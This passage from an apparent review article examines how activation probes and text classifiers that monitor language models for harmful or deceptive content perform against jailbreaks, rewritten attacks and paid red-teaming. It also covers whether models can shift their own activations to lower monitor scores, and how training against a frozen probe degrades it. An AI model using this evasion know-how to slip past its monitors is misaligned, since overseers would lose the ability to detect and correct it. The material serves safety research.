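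The two designs handle high probe scores differently. Anthropic's classifier checks even the exchanges with the highest scores, so it can correct a confident false alarm. The Gemini cascade counts any request above the upper threshold as an attack without a further check, which saves calls but leaves such errors uncorrected.

Running both detectors on every input would let the text classifier check attacks that the probe scores low, but it would take the classifier's full compute. In a cascade, the first stage has to work on every kind of input the system receives. If the linear probe that missed 99.1% of Kramár and colleagues' long attacks came first, with a similar threshold, even a perfect language model behind it would receive fewer than one in a hundred of those attacks.

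## How well do monitors withstand people who try to evade them?

The long attacks that got past two of the Gemini probes weren't written to fool a monitor. Someone determined to get a forbidden answer will word their requests more carefully. Google tested its probes against automatically generated attacks, and Anthropic offered people money to break the systems that guard its models.

### Known jailbreaks and rewritten attacks

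Kramár and colleagues ran two tests with hostile text. In the first, they applied published jailbreaks to the 918 short attack prompts in their test set, which produced 17,108 prompts, or about 19 versions of each request. In the second, they used 431 attack prompts that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten. They call the second test "adaptive red teaming", but it is closer to a static test because nobody tuned the prompts to the probes and every monitor received the same ones. An earlier version let the attacking model try again with feedback, but they dropped it because it did not do significantly better than a single attempt.

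The table gives error rates in per cent, using the thresholds from the main experiment. The probe marked as selected is the one used in the Gemini cascade.

| Monitor | Plain attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Benign security questions flagged | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention (selected) | 8.6 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
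| Rolling attention, maximum added after training | 8.1 | 3.6 | 23.0 | 12.8 | 1.9 |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 9.7 | 11.3 | 27.6 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| Linear, mean | 13.7 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 11.4 | 0.5 |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 16.8 | 13.6 |
| Attention, maximum added after training | 8.4 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 17.4 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 0.7 |
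| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text | 16.0 | 10.6 | 33.9 | 6.7 | 0.2 |

The selected probe missed 2.4% of the known jailbreaks, far fewer than either language model. But it missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks (183 of 431), while Flash missed 20.7% and Pro missed 33.9%. Whether this probe is more robust than a text classifier therefore depends on the test.

Oddly, the selected probe caught a larger share of the jailbreaks than of the plain attacks they came from. A likely reason is that many jailbreaks add text that raises the score by itself. Mishra and colleagues' probes similarly flagged harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers. The Gemini test sets contain no benign requests with the same jailbreaks applied, so the 2.4% doesn't show whether the probe detects the harm or the jailbreak. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) proposes checking this by measuring false positives on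 benign requests under the same conditions as the attacks, because a monitor can look robust when it is stopping anything with the surface features of an attack template.

Detecting jailbreaks is still useful because few people with harmless questions use them. But a harmful request written in ordinary prose lacks that cue, which may be why the rewritten attacks did so much better against the selected probe.

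The pooling rule also greatly affects how many jailbreaks a probe misses. The linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 70.5% of the known jailbreaks, while the one that takes the highest running average missed 3.0%, even though they flagged almost the same share of ordinary short prompts (1.05% and 1.01%). The two probes differ only in their pooling rule, so most of the first probe's misses probably come from dilution, as they did with the long prompts.

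The rewritten attacks were harder for every kind of monitor except the one that flagged long benign prompts most often. Flash and Pro missed them slightly more than twice as often as the plain attacks, and the selected probe missed them five times as often. So these prompts are also hard to classify from the text, but the probe had an additional weakness.

Some of the gap between the probe and Flash arises because Flash flags inputs more readily. Flash flagged 14.1% of benign questions about security, while the selected probe flagged 6.7%. Pro also flagged 6.7%, and the gap between the probe and Pro on rewritten attacks is only 8.6 percentage points. The version of rolling attention with a maximum flagged nearly as many security questions as Flash and missed nearly as few rewritten attacks, but the researchers did not select it because its results varied more between training runs. AlphaEvolve's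 design, however, flagged the fewest security questions in the table and still missed only 27.6% of the rewritten attacks, so a probe can evidently get below the 42.5% miss rate without flagging more benign questions.

Even the 2.4% average miss rate deserves some caution, because it doesn't determine how many requests have at least one version that gets through. About 412 of the 17,108 prompts were missed. Those misses could cover as few as about 22 of the 918 requests, if they were concentrated, or as many as 412 (45%), if they were spread as widely as possible. The share of requests with such a version matters to a person who tries the whole list of jailbreaks on one request.

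### Why the lowest miss rate is not a success

The attention probe with a maximum added after training missed the fewest rewritten attacks, 17 of 431 (3.9%), and only 0.8% of the known jailbreaks. But it also flags 44.0% of long benign prompts and 70.5% of benign multi-turn conversations, so its low miss rates may partly reflect a tendency to flag too much of everything.

This design is somewhat selective, since it flagged only 1.9% of ordinary short prompts. That rate would still produce 19,000 false alarms per million prompts, compared with about 7,000 for the selected probe. It also flagged 17.4% of the benign security questions. A higher threshold would reduce these false alarms, but the design then misses far more of the plain attacks, and presumably of the rewritten ones too.

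The two monitors that missed the fewest rewritten attacks, both probes, also raised by far the most false alarms on benign multi-turn conversations. The second-best probe missed 14.2% of the rewritten attacks and flagged 75.4% of the benign conversations. No other monitor in the study flagged more than a quarter of the benign conversations.

Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and they cite work arguing that doing so is extremely hard and perhaps impossible. They describe jailbreak success in this domain as very high, on the grounds that every method is vulnerable on at least 1% of queries, although their table lists 0.8% for the probe just described. They suspect that wrong labels cause some of the apparent errors.

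### Four rounds of attacks on Anthropic's classifiers

In Anthropic's tests, Cunningham and colleagues challenged people to find a single strategy that would get a guarded model to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants could keep trying, and the maximum reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the round.

Language models graded each answer against a list of points taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. A strategy that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions was a "high-risk vulnerability". Here, a universal jailbreak is a strategy that succeeded on all eight.

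| System | Guarded model | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 27 hours on average for the four universal ones |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 100 hours for the one universal one |
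| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 33 hours on average |
| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 30 hours |

The last system, the only one with a probe, has the lowest rate, and nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for it. The researchers estimate from server logs that people spent 1,736 hours attacking it. They give no comparable total for the other three systems, so we can compare effort only by the number of attempts.

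This is a good record, but the difference from the earlier systems is based on very few vulnerabilities. Participants found one in the last system in 198,000 attempts. If they had found two, its rate would have been 0.0101 per thousand attempts, higher than for either of the two systems before it. At the rate of the cascade with two text classifiers, they would have found 1.7 on average in the same number of attempts.

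The comparison with the oldest system provides only slightly stronger evidence. Of the attempts on these two systems, 22% targeted the newest. If both were equally hard to break and the discoveries were independent, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of their 14 vulnerabilities would be in the newest system. The data are therefore compatible with either a large improvement or no improvement.

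Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the quickest discovery of a vulnerability took longer for the newest system than for any other. But that system had only one discovery, so its quickest time is also its average, whereas the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually take much less time than their average. The five vulnerabilities in the previous system took an average of 33 hours to find, slightly longer than the one in the newest system.

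The success rate per attempt also depends on how people use their attempts. In the last round, participants made about 114 attempts per hour of estimated effort. Starting with the third system, Anthropic let them query the model without using up credits, which may have encouraged throwaway attempts. More throwaway attempts would lower the rate without making the system any harder to break.

Between the second and third rounds, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with the grading criteria, and shifted more of the reward to strategies that got every question answered. Some of these changes could help attackers, and others could discourage them from reporting partial successes. The third and fourth rounds used the same revised protocol, so comparing them is fairer, although the guarded model was different.

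### What the record says about the probe

The test measured the whole system, since an attacker had to overcome both the cascade and Claude's own training to refuse. Between the third and fourth systems, Anthropic replaced the first text classifier with a probe, added the probe's score to the final decision and switched to another Claude model. Any of these changes, or chance, could have affected the result.

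To isolate the probe's effect, Anthropic would have to run the same programme on the same model with and without the probe. The comparison on 7,000 stored attacks comes closer to this, but those attacks are fixed and don't change in response to the probe. Together, the two tests support using a probe in a cascade, but neither measures how long a probe would withstand attacks on its own.

The strict definition of success also excludes partial successes. A strategy wouldn't count as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to five of the eight questions, or if it got answers to all eight but scored only 40% of what the unguarded model did. The 198,000 attempts could therefore have produced harmful answers beyond those from the one vulnerability counted.

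Results also depend on who takes part. No participant in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two text classifiers, but according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the programme found some, using substantial effort and automated tools. The paper reports no comparable expert result for the system with the probe, so "no universal jailbreak" may partly reflect the limits of the people who looked for one.

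An attack may also succeed because of faults outside the detector. During development and red-teaming, the Anthropic researchers found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could create effective jailbreaks. Even a probe with perfect weights can miss an attack if the system fails to run it on part of the conversation or mishandles its score.

### Do monitors raise the cost of evasion, or fail once someone targets them?

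Some researchers emphasise that monitors force attackers to spend more time and resources on evasion, while others stress that a determined attacker eventually succeeds. The results so far lend some support to both views.

The hours in Anthropic's table are the most direct evidence of how much work evasion takes. Even people with a financial incentive typically needed several days of work to find a high-risk vulnerability. Evasion can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with each of two attacks of the general kind that had defeated the oldest system. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the monitor may therefore receive worse instructions. But the researchers worry that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy less, as the difference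 between these two suggests.

These costs come from systems made up mostly of text classifiers. Anthropic's announcement of its system, *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, argues that activation probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's final output more easily than its internal representations. An earlier paper, *Activation Monitoring*, reports that activation monitors withstood attacks better than text classifiers at every level of attacker access it tested.

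Anthropic's argument is plausible but incomplete. An attacker can get past a linear probe by lowering its score, which is one weighted sum of the model's activations, without controlling the model's internal representations in general. Changes of language, length or style have unintentionally lowered the scores of several probes. Part of a deployed probe's protection is that users can't see its score, so they can't tell whether a new wording has brought them closer to evading it. A text classifier with a hidden score would have the same protection.

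The claim in *Activation Monitoring* is also relative, since a probe can be more robust than a text classifier and still fail often. In the Gemini study, the selected probe was more robust on one test and less robust on the other. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey et al., 2024) reports that attacks designed to disguise a model's activations could cut the recall of harmfulness probes from 100% to 0% while still succeeding as jailbreaks 90% of the time. Some probe designs were more robust than others.

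Later testing has weakened the case for treating any of these systems as secure. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated attack that succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic has used that name for versions with and without a probe, so the announcement is clearer evidence about these classifiers in general than about activation monitoring. AISI has found jailbreaks for every model it has tested, but it said in the same announcement that some safeguards now take more time, effort and expertise to break.

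AISI's two observations are compatible, and I think they describe the situation better than either slogan does.

A defence that fails against everyone who tries hard enough can still stop most other people. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that social media posts make jailbreaking look very easy, while some company papers make it look very hard. Part of the reason is surely that they count different things as a jailbreak. Someone can post about a single harmful answer from one model, but Anthropic's programme required detailed answers to most of a fixed list of questions.

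Making a monitor harder to evade gives less protection if attackers can share what they find. If a universal jailbreak takes 100 hours to discover and a thousand people then use it, that is six minutes of work per person. If the developer notices it after the first few uses and retrains the monitor, each new attacker has to start again. FAR.AI's team has worked with Anthropic to find attacks on the classifiers, report them and help fix them. Developers therefore need to know how long a vulnerability keeps working as well as how many hours it takes to find, but neither the Gemini study nor Anthropic's four rounds measured how long vulnerabilities last.

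## Can a model change its own activations when a prompt asks it to?

A sentence's activations depend partly on the text before it, so an instruction earlier in the prompt can change a monitor's score for the same sentence. If a model could lower its score when told to, it could give the same deceptive answer with less risk of being flagged. Researchers have tested this mainly with a method borrowed from neuroscience.

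### Neurofeedback in people and in language models

In neurofeedback, people try to change their own brain activity while they watch a live measure of it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) describes a typical experiment. A scanner records a subject's brain activity while the subject looks at a picture, and a classifier turns the recording into a number that sets the size of a circle on a screen. The subject tries to enlarge the circle without knowing what it measures, and learns by trial and error which mental states make it grow.

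*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* adapted this method to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models in 2025. The researchers used short first-person sentences describing moral and immoral behaviour. For each sentence, they averaged the activations at one layer over all tokens, measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction, and turned the result into a label of 0 or 1. The model received up to 256 sentences with their labels, which were its only information about the direction. One direction came from a linear probe for morality. The others were principal components, ranging from those along which activations vary a lot to those along which they hardly vary.

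The models had three tasks:

- **Reporting.** The model predicts the label of a new sentence.
- **Explicit control.** The model writes a new sentence that should get a given label.
- **Implicit control.** The researchers insert a randomly chosen sentence as the model's reply, so the model can't affect the score through its choice of words.

In the reporting task, Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate as it saw more examples. It did best on the morality direction, and better on components with more variation. But it did much worse than an ideal observer with full access to the activations could.

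For the control tasks, the researchers measured how far apart the scores were when the model was aiming for label 1 and when it was aiming for label 0, in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean score aiming for 1} - \text{mean score aiming for 0}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

In explicit control, the morality direction was again the easiest to move, and high-variance components were easier to move than low-variance ones. The effects tended to be larger in bigger models and in deeper layers. Llama-3.1-70B could sometimes push its score on the morality direction beyond the range that ordinary sentences produce. The control was not very precise, though. Prompts that targeted a high-variance component usually moved it less than prompts that targeted some other direction did.

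Implicit control followed a similar pattern, but the effects were much smaller and close to zero in early layers. Most of the effect in explicit control therefore came from the words the model wrote.

When a model gets a good morality score by writing a kind sentence, the monitor has correctly scored a harmless text. Explicit control would count as evasion only if the model wrote immoral sentences that the monitor scored as moral, which it wasn't instructed to do in the study. Implicit control is closer to evasion because the score changes while the words stay the same.

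### Could an outsider do the same?

Aoki and colleagues object that neither task requires a model to have access to its own activations. The model may be inferring from the labelled examples that label 1 goes with kind behaviour and then writing another kind sentence, as a human reader could.

Their argument relies on the philosophical idea of privileged access, a way of knowing one's own mental states that other people lack. You can tell that you are hungry without observing your behaviour, but other people have to infer it from what you say and do. Aoki and colleagues say that a language model has strict privileged access to a quantity if the model can obtain it through its internal states and an observer with only the input and output texts can't reliably recover it.

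A test can easily miss this distinction. In an earlier experiment, a model correctly reported its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Song and colleagues later found that the model's answers followed the style of the text it had just written. After a prompt for a "crazy" sentence, it tended to report a high temperature, whatever the real setting was. A different model could guess the temperature just as well from the text.

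The objection also applies to implicit control. A model that has seen the examples may plan to write a kind sentence, and its activations may still reflect that plan when the researchers replace its reply with something else. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic makes a similar criticism of the 2025 study and concedes that it partly applies to his own experiments, described below.

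If planning a kind sentence improves the score of an unkind one, the monitor's score is misleading whether or not the model has insight into its activations. But the plan and the text differed in this experiment only because the researchers overwrote the reply. In ordinary use, a model that plans a kind sentence will usually write one.

### A fixed sentence and an unexplained score

Aoki and colleagues designed a test in which the text does not reveal the target. They told the model to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score, without explaining how they calculated it. The score came from a probe on the model's activations for that sentence, so the model had to raise it by trial and error.

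In one version, the score was the probe's output on a scale from 0 to 100. A second version reversed the scale, and a third used random numbers as the score. A model that can control its activations should raise the probe's output in the first version and lower it in the second.

The researchers tested two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen3 models, ranging from 8 to 70 billion parameters. They used probes for sentiment, morality and truth at five depths. On the sentiment data at the middle layer, the probe's output rose over the session in all three versions, even when the scores were random. Without the other versions for comparison, this rise could have been mistaken for evidence that the models were controlling their activations.

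Altogether, they ran 120 statistical tests. Half compared the probe's output on the last turn between the normal and reversed scores, and half compared how the model itself classified the sentence when asked. After a correction for the number of tests, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction. The results were uneven:

| Tests | Significant results |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | 24 of 40 |
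| Morality | 13 of 40 |
| Truth | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-8B, all three datasets | 19 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B, all three datasets | 6 of 30 |

All the effects were small, with $d$ below 0.5 for the probe's output. If the scores follow bell curves, a $d$ of 0.5 means a randomly chosen score from one version would exceed a randomly chosen score from the other 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

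Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models did not show reliable control. That is fair, but 45 significant results are too many to dismiss as chance, so some models probably did respond slightly to the feedback. The test was also demanding, since the probes averaged only 73.1% accuracy and their feedback may have been a poor guide to the feature they were meant to measure. The study showed that the models in the 2025 experiment could have merely copied a pattern in the text, but not that they did.

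### Separating three explanations

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility directly in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They distinguished three explanations for why a model's score might move as instructed, and varied who wrote the sentences to tell these explanations apart. The table shows which explanations remain possible in each set-up.

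| Explanation | The model writes | Another model writes | The sentence is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer learns from the conversation which sentences score well | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| The model uses access to its own activations to choose sentences | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| The model changes how it processes a given sentence | Possible | Possible | Possible |

In the free-writing experiment, five models took turns as the writer and as the subject whose activations produced the score. Each session lasted 20 turns. Most of the 42 scores had no obvious connection to the text's meaning. Some measured position along a random direction, and others measured how sharply the activations changed direction from one token to the next. The researchers scaled the scores so that the middle 98% of a reference set of sentences spanned 100 points. They also ran matching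 sessions with random scores and subtracted the results, which removed changes unrelated to the feedback.

Some writers are better at this task than others, and some subjects' scores are easier to move. The researchers therefore predicted the effect of writer $W$ on subject $S$ as

$$\text{effect}(W \to S) \approx m + a_W + b_S$$

where $m$ is the average effect, $a_W$ is the writer's skill and $b_S$ is how easily the subject's scores move. They estimated these values only from pairs in which the writer and subject were different models. Suppose the average effect is 5 points, and a model has a skill of +4 and a susceptibility of +2. The formula predicts that it will move its own scores by 11 points. If it actually moves them by 20, the extra 9 points suggest that it has information about itself that outside writers lack.

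By the last turn, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points in the requested direction, and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. The other three models had moved theirs by at most one point. But Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts, and no model did significantly better on itself than the formula predicted. Baldelli and colleagues therefore found no evidence that models used access to their own activations to choose sentences.

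They also found signs that at least part of the large effects in Gemma and Qwen came from learning which sentences scored well, not just from processing the sentences differently. If different processing were the only cause, the two models' scores should have moved no matter which model wrote the sentences, but two of the outside writers, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B, couldn't move them. Even a score based on a random direction was predictable enough from the text for a capable writer to learn how to move it.

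In the fixed-sentence experiment, ten models received the same reply for 30 turns while trying to raise or lower the score. With sessions that had random scores again subtracted, Qwen3.5-27B had the largest gap between these two conditions, at 1.8 points. Qwen3.6-27B had a gap of 1.1 points, and Gemma-4-31B had one of only 0.4. None of the other seven models had a gap of more than 0.2 points in either direction. Three models therefore have some control over how they process a sentence, but its effect is at most about a tenth as strong as that of free writing.

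### The same test with safety monitors

Baldelli and colleagues then replaced the artificial scores with six monitors, which detected false statements, deception, immoral actions, negative sentiment, negative emotion and formal style. They told eight models to lower the score while repeating sentences that already had a moderate or high one, such as a salesperson's lie about a dog breed's health. On average over the six monitors, no model lowered the score.

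Only Qwen3.5-27B showed any control in the right direction. Its score rose under both instructions, but rose about one point more when the researchers asked for an increase. This difference appeared only when they hadn't told the model what the monitor detected.

Telling the models what the monitor detected mostly worsened their results. Three models had a gap of up to one point in the wrong direction, largely because an instruction to lower the score raised it instead. One possible reason is that an instruction to reduce deception has to mention deception, and the mention itself may affect the activations.

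Letting the models reason in writing before each reply didn't help consistently. Qwen3.5-27B reached a gap of up to five points in the early turns, but the gap had reversed by the seventh. When the same model didn't know what the score meant, it had a lasting gap in the right direction on only one monitor, the one for false statements. With eight models and six monitors, though, a few such results are hard to interpret.

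The drift in the monitors' scores may matter more to developers. Over a session, scores for the same sentence drifted by tens of points on a scale from 0 to 100, whether the feedback was real or random. The repetitive conversation changed the scores much more than any attempt at control did. Like shifts caused by length or style, this one occurred without anyone optimizing for it.

### Holding a concept in mind or keeping it out

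Models control their activations much better when the prompt names the concept than when they have to discover it from scores. Lindsey asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". He measured how closely the activations for the copied sentence aligned with a direction for that word. In every model, the alignment was stronger when the model was told to think about the word. Promising a reward for thinking about it worked about as well as a direct instruction. Simply mentioning the word in a positive or negative phrase had a weaker effect or none, so the difference wasn't just a response to the word "not".

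When told not to think about the word, most of the models still represented it more strongly than unrelated words. In newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, this representation faded by the last layer, so it had almost no effect on the text. Lindsey cautions that this kind of control may not require awareness of internal states.

*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera et al., 2026) reports similar tests on 25 open models with between 4 and 744 billion parameters, using ten harmless concepts such as bread and volcanoes. Nearly all the models could strengthen a concept's signal on request, and most could scale it to the requested intensity. None could confine the change to a chosen layer.

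When asked to keep a concept out of their activations, models mostly returned it to the level it has when it isn't mentioned. At the best layer, Gemma-4-31B pushed the concept 1.45 standard deviations below that level, but no other model exceeded 0.56.

They also trained linear probes to detect the concepts in nine of the models, with thresholds set to flag 1% of trials that had no such instruction. The probes caught nearly every case where a model was holding the concept in mind, except in the two newest model families. When models were instructed to keep the concept out of mind, the probes caught only 5% to 21% of cases. Monitors that translate activations into words also missed many cases. One named the concept in 32% of the cases where Gemma 3 27B was holding it in mind, and in none of the 500 where the model was keeping it out.

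Kowalski and colleagues call these misses evasion, which is debatable. A model doesn't need to represent bread to copy a sentence about a bus, so if it follows an instruction not to think about bread, a bread detector may be correct to detect nothing. Evasion would require the model to keep using a concept while hiding it from the monitor, for example by planning a lie without any detectable sign of deception.

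Another experiment used a more realistic task, but it tested only whether a model could strengthen a concept, not whether it could keep one out. Gemma 3 27B had to factor polynomials while holding in mind a concept that was irrelevant to the solutions. It could still do this on problems hard enough to reduce its accuracy from 96% to 11%, although the signal was uncertain on the hardest ones. The instruction to hold the concept in mind didn't lower its accuracy at any level of difficulty.

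It is also unclear which models have the most control. Kowalski and colleagues combined six measures into one score, which didn't rise with model size. Llama 3.1 8B came first, and newer models within a family often scored lower than older ones. Qwen3.5-9B had the third-highest score of the 25 models, yet it showed no control in Baldelli and colleagues' fixed-sentence experiment. Qwen3.6-27B had the third-lowest score but was one of the three models that did show control in that experiment. Following an instruction about a named concept is evidently a different ability from learning to change an unexplained score.

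### From a moved score to a missed flag

A rough calculation shows how much these effects could raise a monitor's miss rate. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of benign texts, and harmful texts score 3.5 standard deviations higher on average. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the monitor misses 12% of the harmful texts. The largest gap in Baldelli and colleagues' fixed-sentence experiment, 1.8 points, is about 0.08 standard deviations. If every harmful score fell by that much, the miss rate would rise to 14%. A fall of 0.5 standard deviations, the upper limit of the effects Aoki and colleagues found, would raise it to 25%.

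An effect that researchers conventionally call small could therefore still be a problem for a monitor. But these figures overstate the danger, because each measures the whole gap between two opposite goals, not the effect of trying to lower a score. They also come from artificial scores or simple probes. In the one experiment that used safety monitors, the models didn't lower the scores on average. By comparison, ordinary typing errors raised the miss rate of David and colleagues' probe by 12 percentage points.

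Neurofeedback also helps a model by showing it its score after every reply, which it wouldn't normally see in use. The prompts in all these studies openly ask for a change in internal states or in a score, and Kowalski and colleagues note that an ordinary transcript monitor would detect such a request immediately. Larger models or better prompts might still produce stronger effects. The largest model in Baldelli and colleagues' study had 32 billion parameters, and nobody searched for the prompts that would give the most control. None of these studies tested whether a model could carry out a harmful task of its own while keeping its score below a fixed threshold.

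The studies found weaker control in the earlier layers. Implicit control was close to zero there in the 2025 study. Baldelli and colleagues' scores barely moved a third of the way through the two Qwen models, and most of the effect appeared two-thirds of the way through. Kowalski and colleagues suggest placing probes at depths where models have less control. This could reduce accuracy, because a probe may work best in the later layers, as the truthfulness probes in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* did.

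## What happens to monitoring when a model is trained against a probe?

Developers could train a model against a harmfulness or deception probe by penalising outputs that score highly on it. This is appealing because the probe might detect misbehaviour that the text doesn't reveal. But training can lower the score either by stopping the misbehaviour or by changing the activations that accompany it. In the second case, the developer loses a working monitor without improving the model's behaviour. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once it is used as a target.

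Training can change activations far more than prompt instructions, which barely moved the scores in the neurofeedback experiments. The effect on monitoring depends largely on whether the probe is frozen, updated or refitted. A frozen probe stays the same while the model trains, whereas researchers train an updated probe further during that time. They train a refitted probe from scratch afterwards to find out what they can still detect.

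### Why a frozen probe is easy to satisfy

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen and updated probes directly. The researchers started with two models that comply with many harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals they had removed. In each of 50 training steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight benign prompts, and a probe scored every token of the answers. If $z$ is a token's score, with positive values indicating harm, the penalty for that token was

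$$\max(0,\ 1 + z)$$

A token scoring +2 added 3 to the penalty, and a token scoring −1 or less added nothing. Another term in the training objective discouraged changes in the model's answers to ordinary requests. The model got no examples of good answers to harmful requests and no reward for refusing, so the probe provided the only training signal against harmful answers.

When the probe was frozen, the penalty fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Their average score on StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how useful an answer would be to someone with a harmful request, stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe.

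The scores had mostly shifted by the same amount, which doesn't have to affect the model's answers. For example, if harmful tokens score +2 and benign tokens score −2, lowering every score by 4 removes the penalty but leaves the gap between the two groups unchanged.

The researchers plotted the Llama model's activations over the first few steps and found that harmful and benign answers remained separable, but both groups drifted towards the harmless side until the harmful ones had crossed the probe's boundary. A lower threshold would presumably have caught most of the harmful answers again.

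### Updating the probe as the model changes

In the other version of the experiment, the researchers trained the probe a little further after every step, using the current model's activations on the same 750 harmful and 750 benign exchanges. If the model had shifted all its activations, the activations on these exchanges shifted too, and the probe's boundary moved with them. A uniform shift therefore reduced the penalty only briefly.

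This time the answers became much less harmful, and the models kept at least 95% of their original performance on general tests. Replacing the probe with a new one after every step worked about as well. Evidently the probe needs to be updated as the model changes, but how it is updated is not important.

The model didn't learn to refuse, though, and explicit refusals made up at most 1% of its answers to harmful requests. A probe can penalise what is wrong with an answer without specifying what a good one would be. The Llama model might treat a request about making a bomb as a cooking question and offer a recipe. Other answers seemed to comply but contained nothing usable, and a large share, especially from Mistral, were broken or repetitive text.

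The results for honesty were more encouraging. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B against deception probes and tested it on 100 prompts from the MASK benchmark, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, and to 0.75 with several per layer. The model's answers remained coherent and often challenged a false premise in the request. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same 100 prompts to select the most honest version of each model.

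Training on activations, unlike training on outputs, also made models resistant to a common procedure for stripping refusals. The procedure raised the StrongREJECT score of the standard Llama model from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of models trained against updated probes by no more than 0.07, presumably because their behaviour didn't depend on refusing. The researchers don't claim that these models are secure, since none of their attacks took the probe training into account.

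### Scoring a different copy of the model

If a probe never scores a model's activations, the model can't lower its score by shifting them. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) tested one method in which the probe scores the model's activations and one in which it doesn't, using a version of Gemma 3 1B with no safety training.

In the first method, preference training, the original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments. A probe scored the replies for toxicity, and the lowest-scoring reply became the preferred one and the highest-scoring the rejected one. Training made the preferred replies more likely relative to the rejected ones. The comparison group used pairs chosen with a text classifier instead of a probe.

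The second method was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict the next token of given texts. The texts here were toxic comments, so the aim was to limit the damage rather than to make the model less toxic than it had been. A frozen probe scored the activations during training, and its estimate of the probability of toxicity, $p$, became part of the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\,p$$

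This formula directly rewards any change in the activations that lowers $p$. Wehner and Fritz then measured how well two kinds of probe detected toxic replies from the trained models. They fitted the held-out probes to the original model's activations and did not use them in training, while they fitted the refitted probes to the trained model's activations.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of refitted probes |
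|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, pairs chosen by text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, pairs chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, pairs chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model's replies were toxic 22% to 23% of the time. Preference training with a probe reduced that share, and toxicity remained easier to detect than after preference training with the text classifier. Supervised training with a probe showed no such advantage over ordinary supervised training. It slightly lowered the AUROC of the probes used in training, but refitted probes did about as well as after training without the probe penalty.

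Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training encourages a model to preserve whatever distinguishes preferred replies from rejected ones. A simpler explanation for why the probe still worked is that it scored activations only before training began, so training couldn't reward later shifts in them. That doesn't explain why the text classifier did worse, because it didn't reward such shifts either.

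The labels may partly explain this. The same text classifier selected the training pairs and later labeled replies as toxic or non-toxic. After the model was trained against that classifier, the replies still labeled toxic may have been mostly borderline cases or labeling errors, which would be hard for any probe to separate from non-toxic replies.

Using ten probes instead of one had no clear benefit in supervised training. In preference training, it reduced the share of pairs that held-out probes ordered wrongly from 6.2% to 0.6%. Wehner and Fritz call the benefit minimal because a developer can refit a probe. But after training with one probe, even refitted probes had an AUROC of only 0.926, so refitting didn't close the gap. The experiment ran each method once and measured toxicity rates on 100 prompts, which is too little evidence to determine whether using several probes is worthwhile.

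### Rewarding factual claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) also scored a different copy of the model, but throughout training. They wanted to reduce false claims in long answers by Gemma 3 12B. Checking every claim with a large language model and a web search is expensive, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro label a set of examples this way and trained probes to predict its labels.

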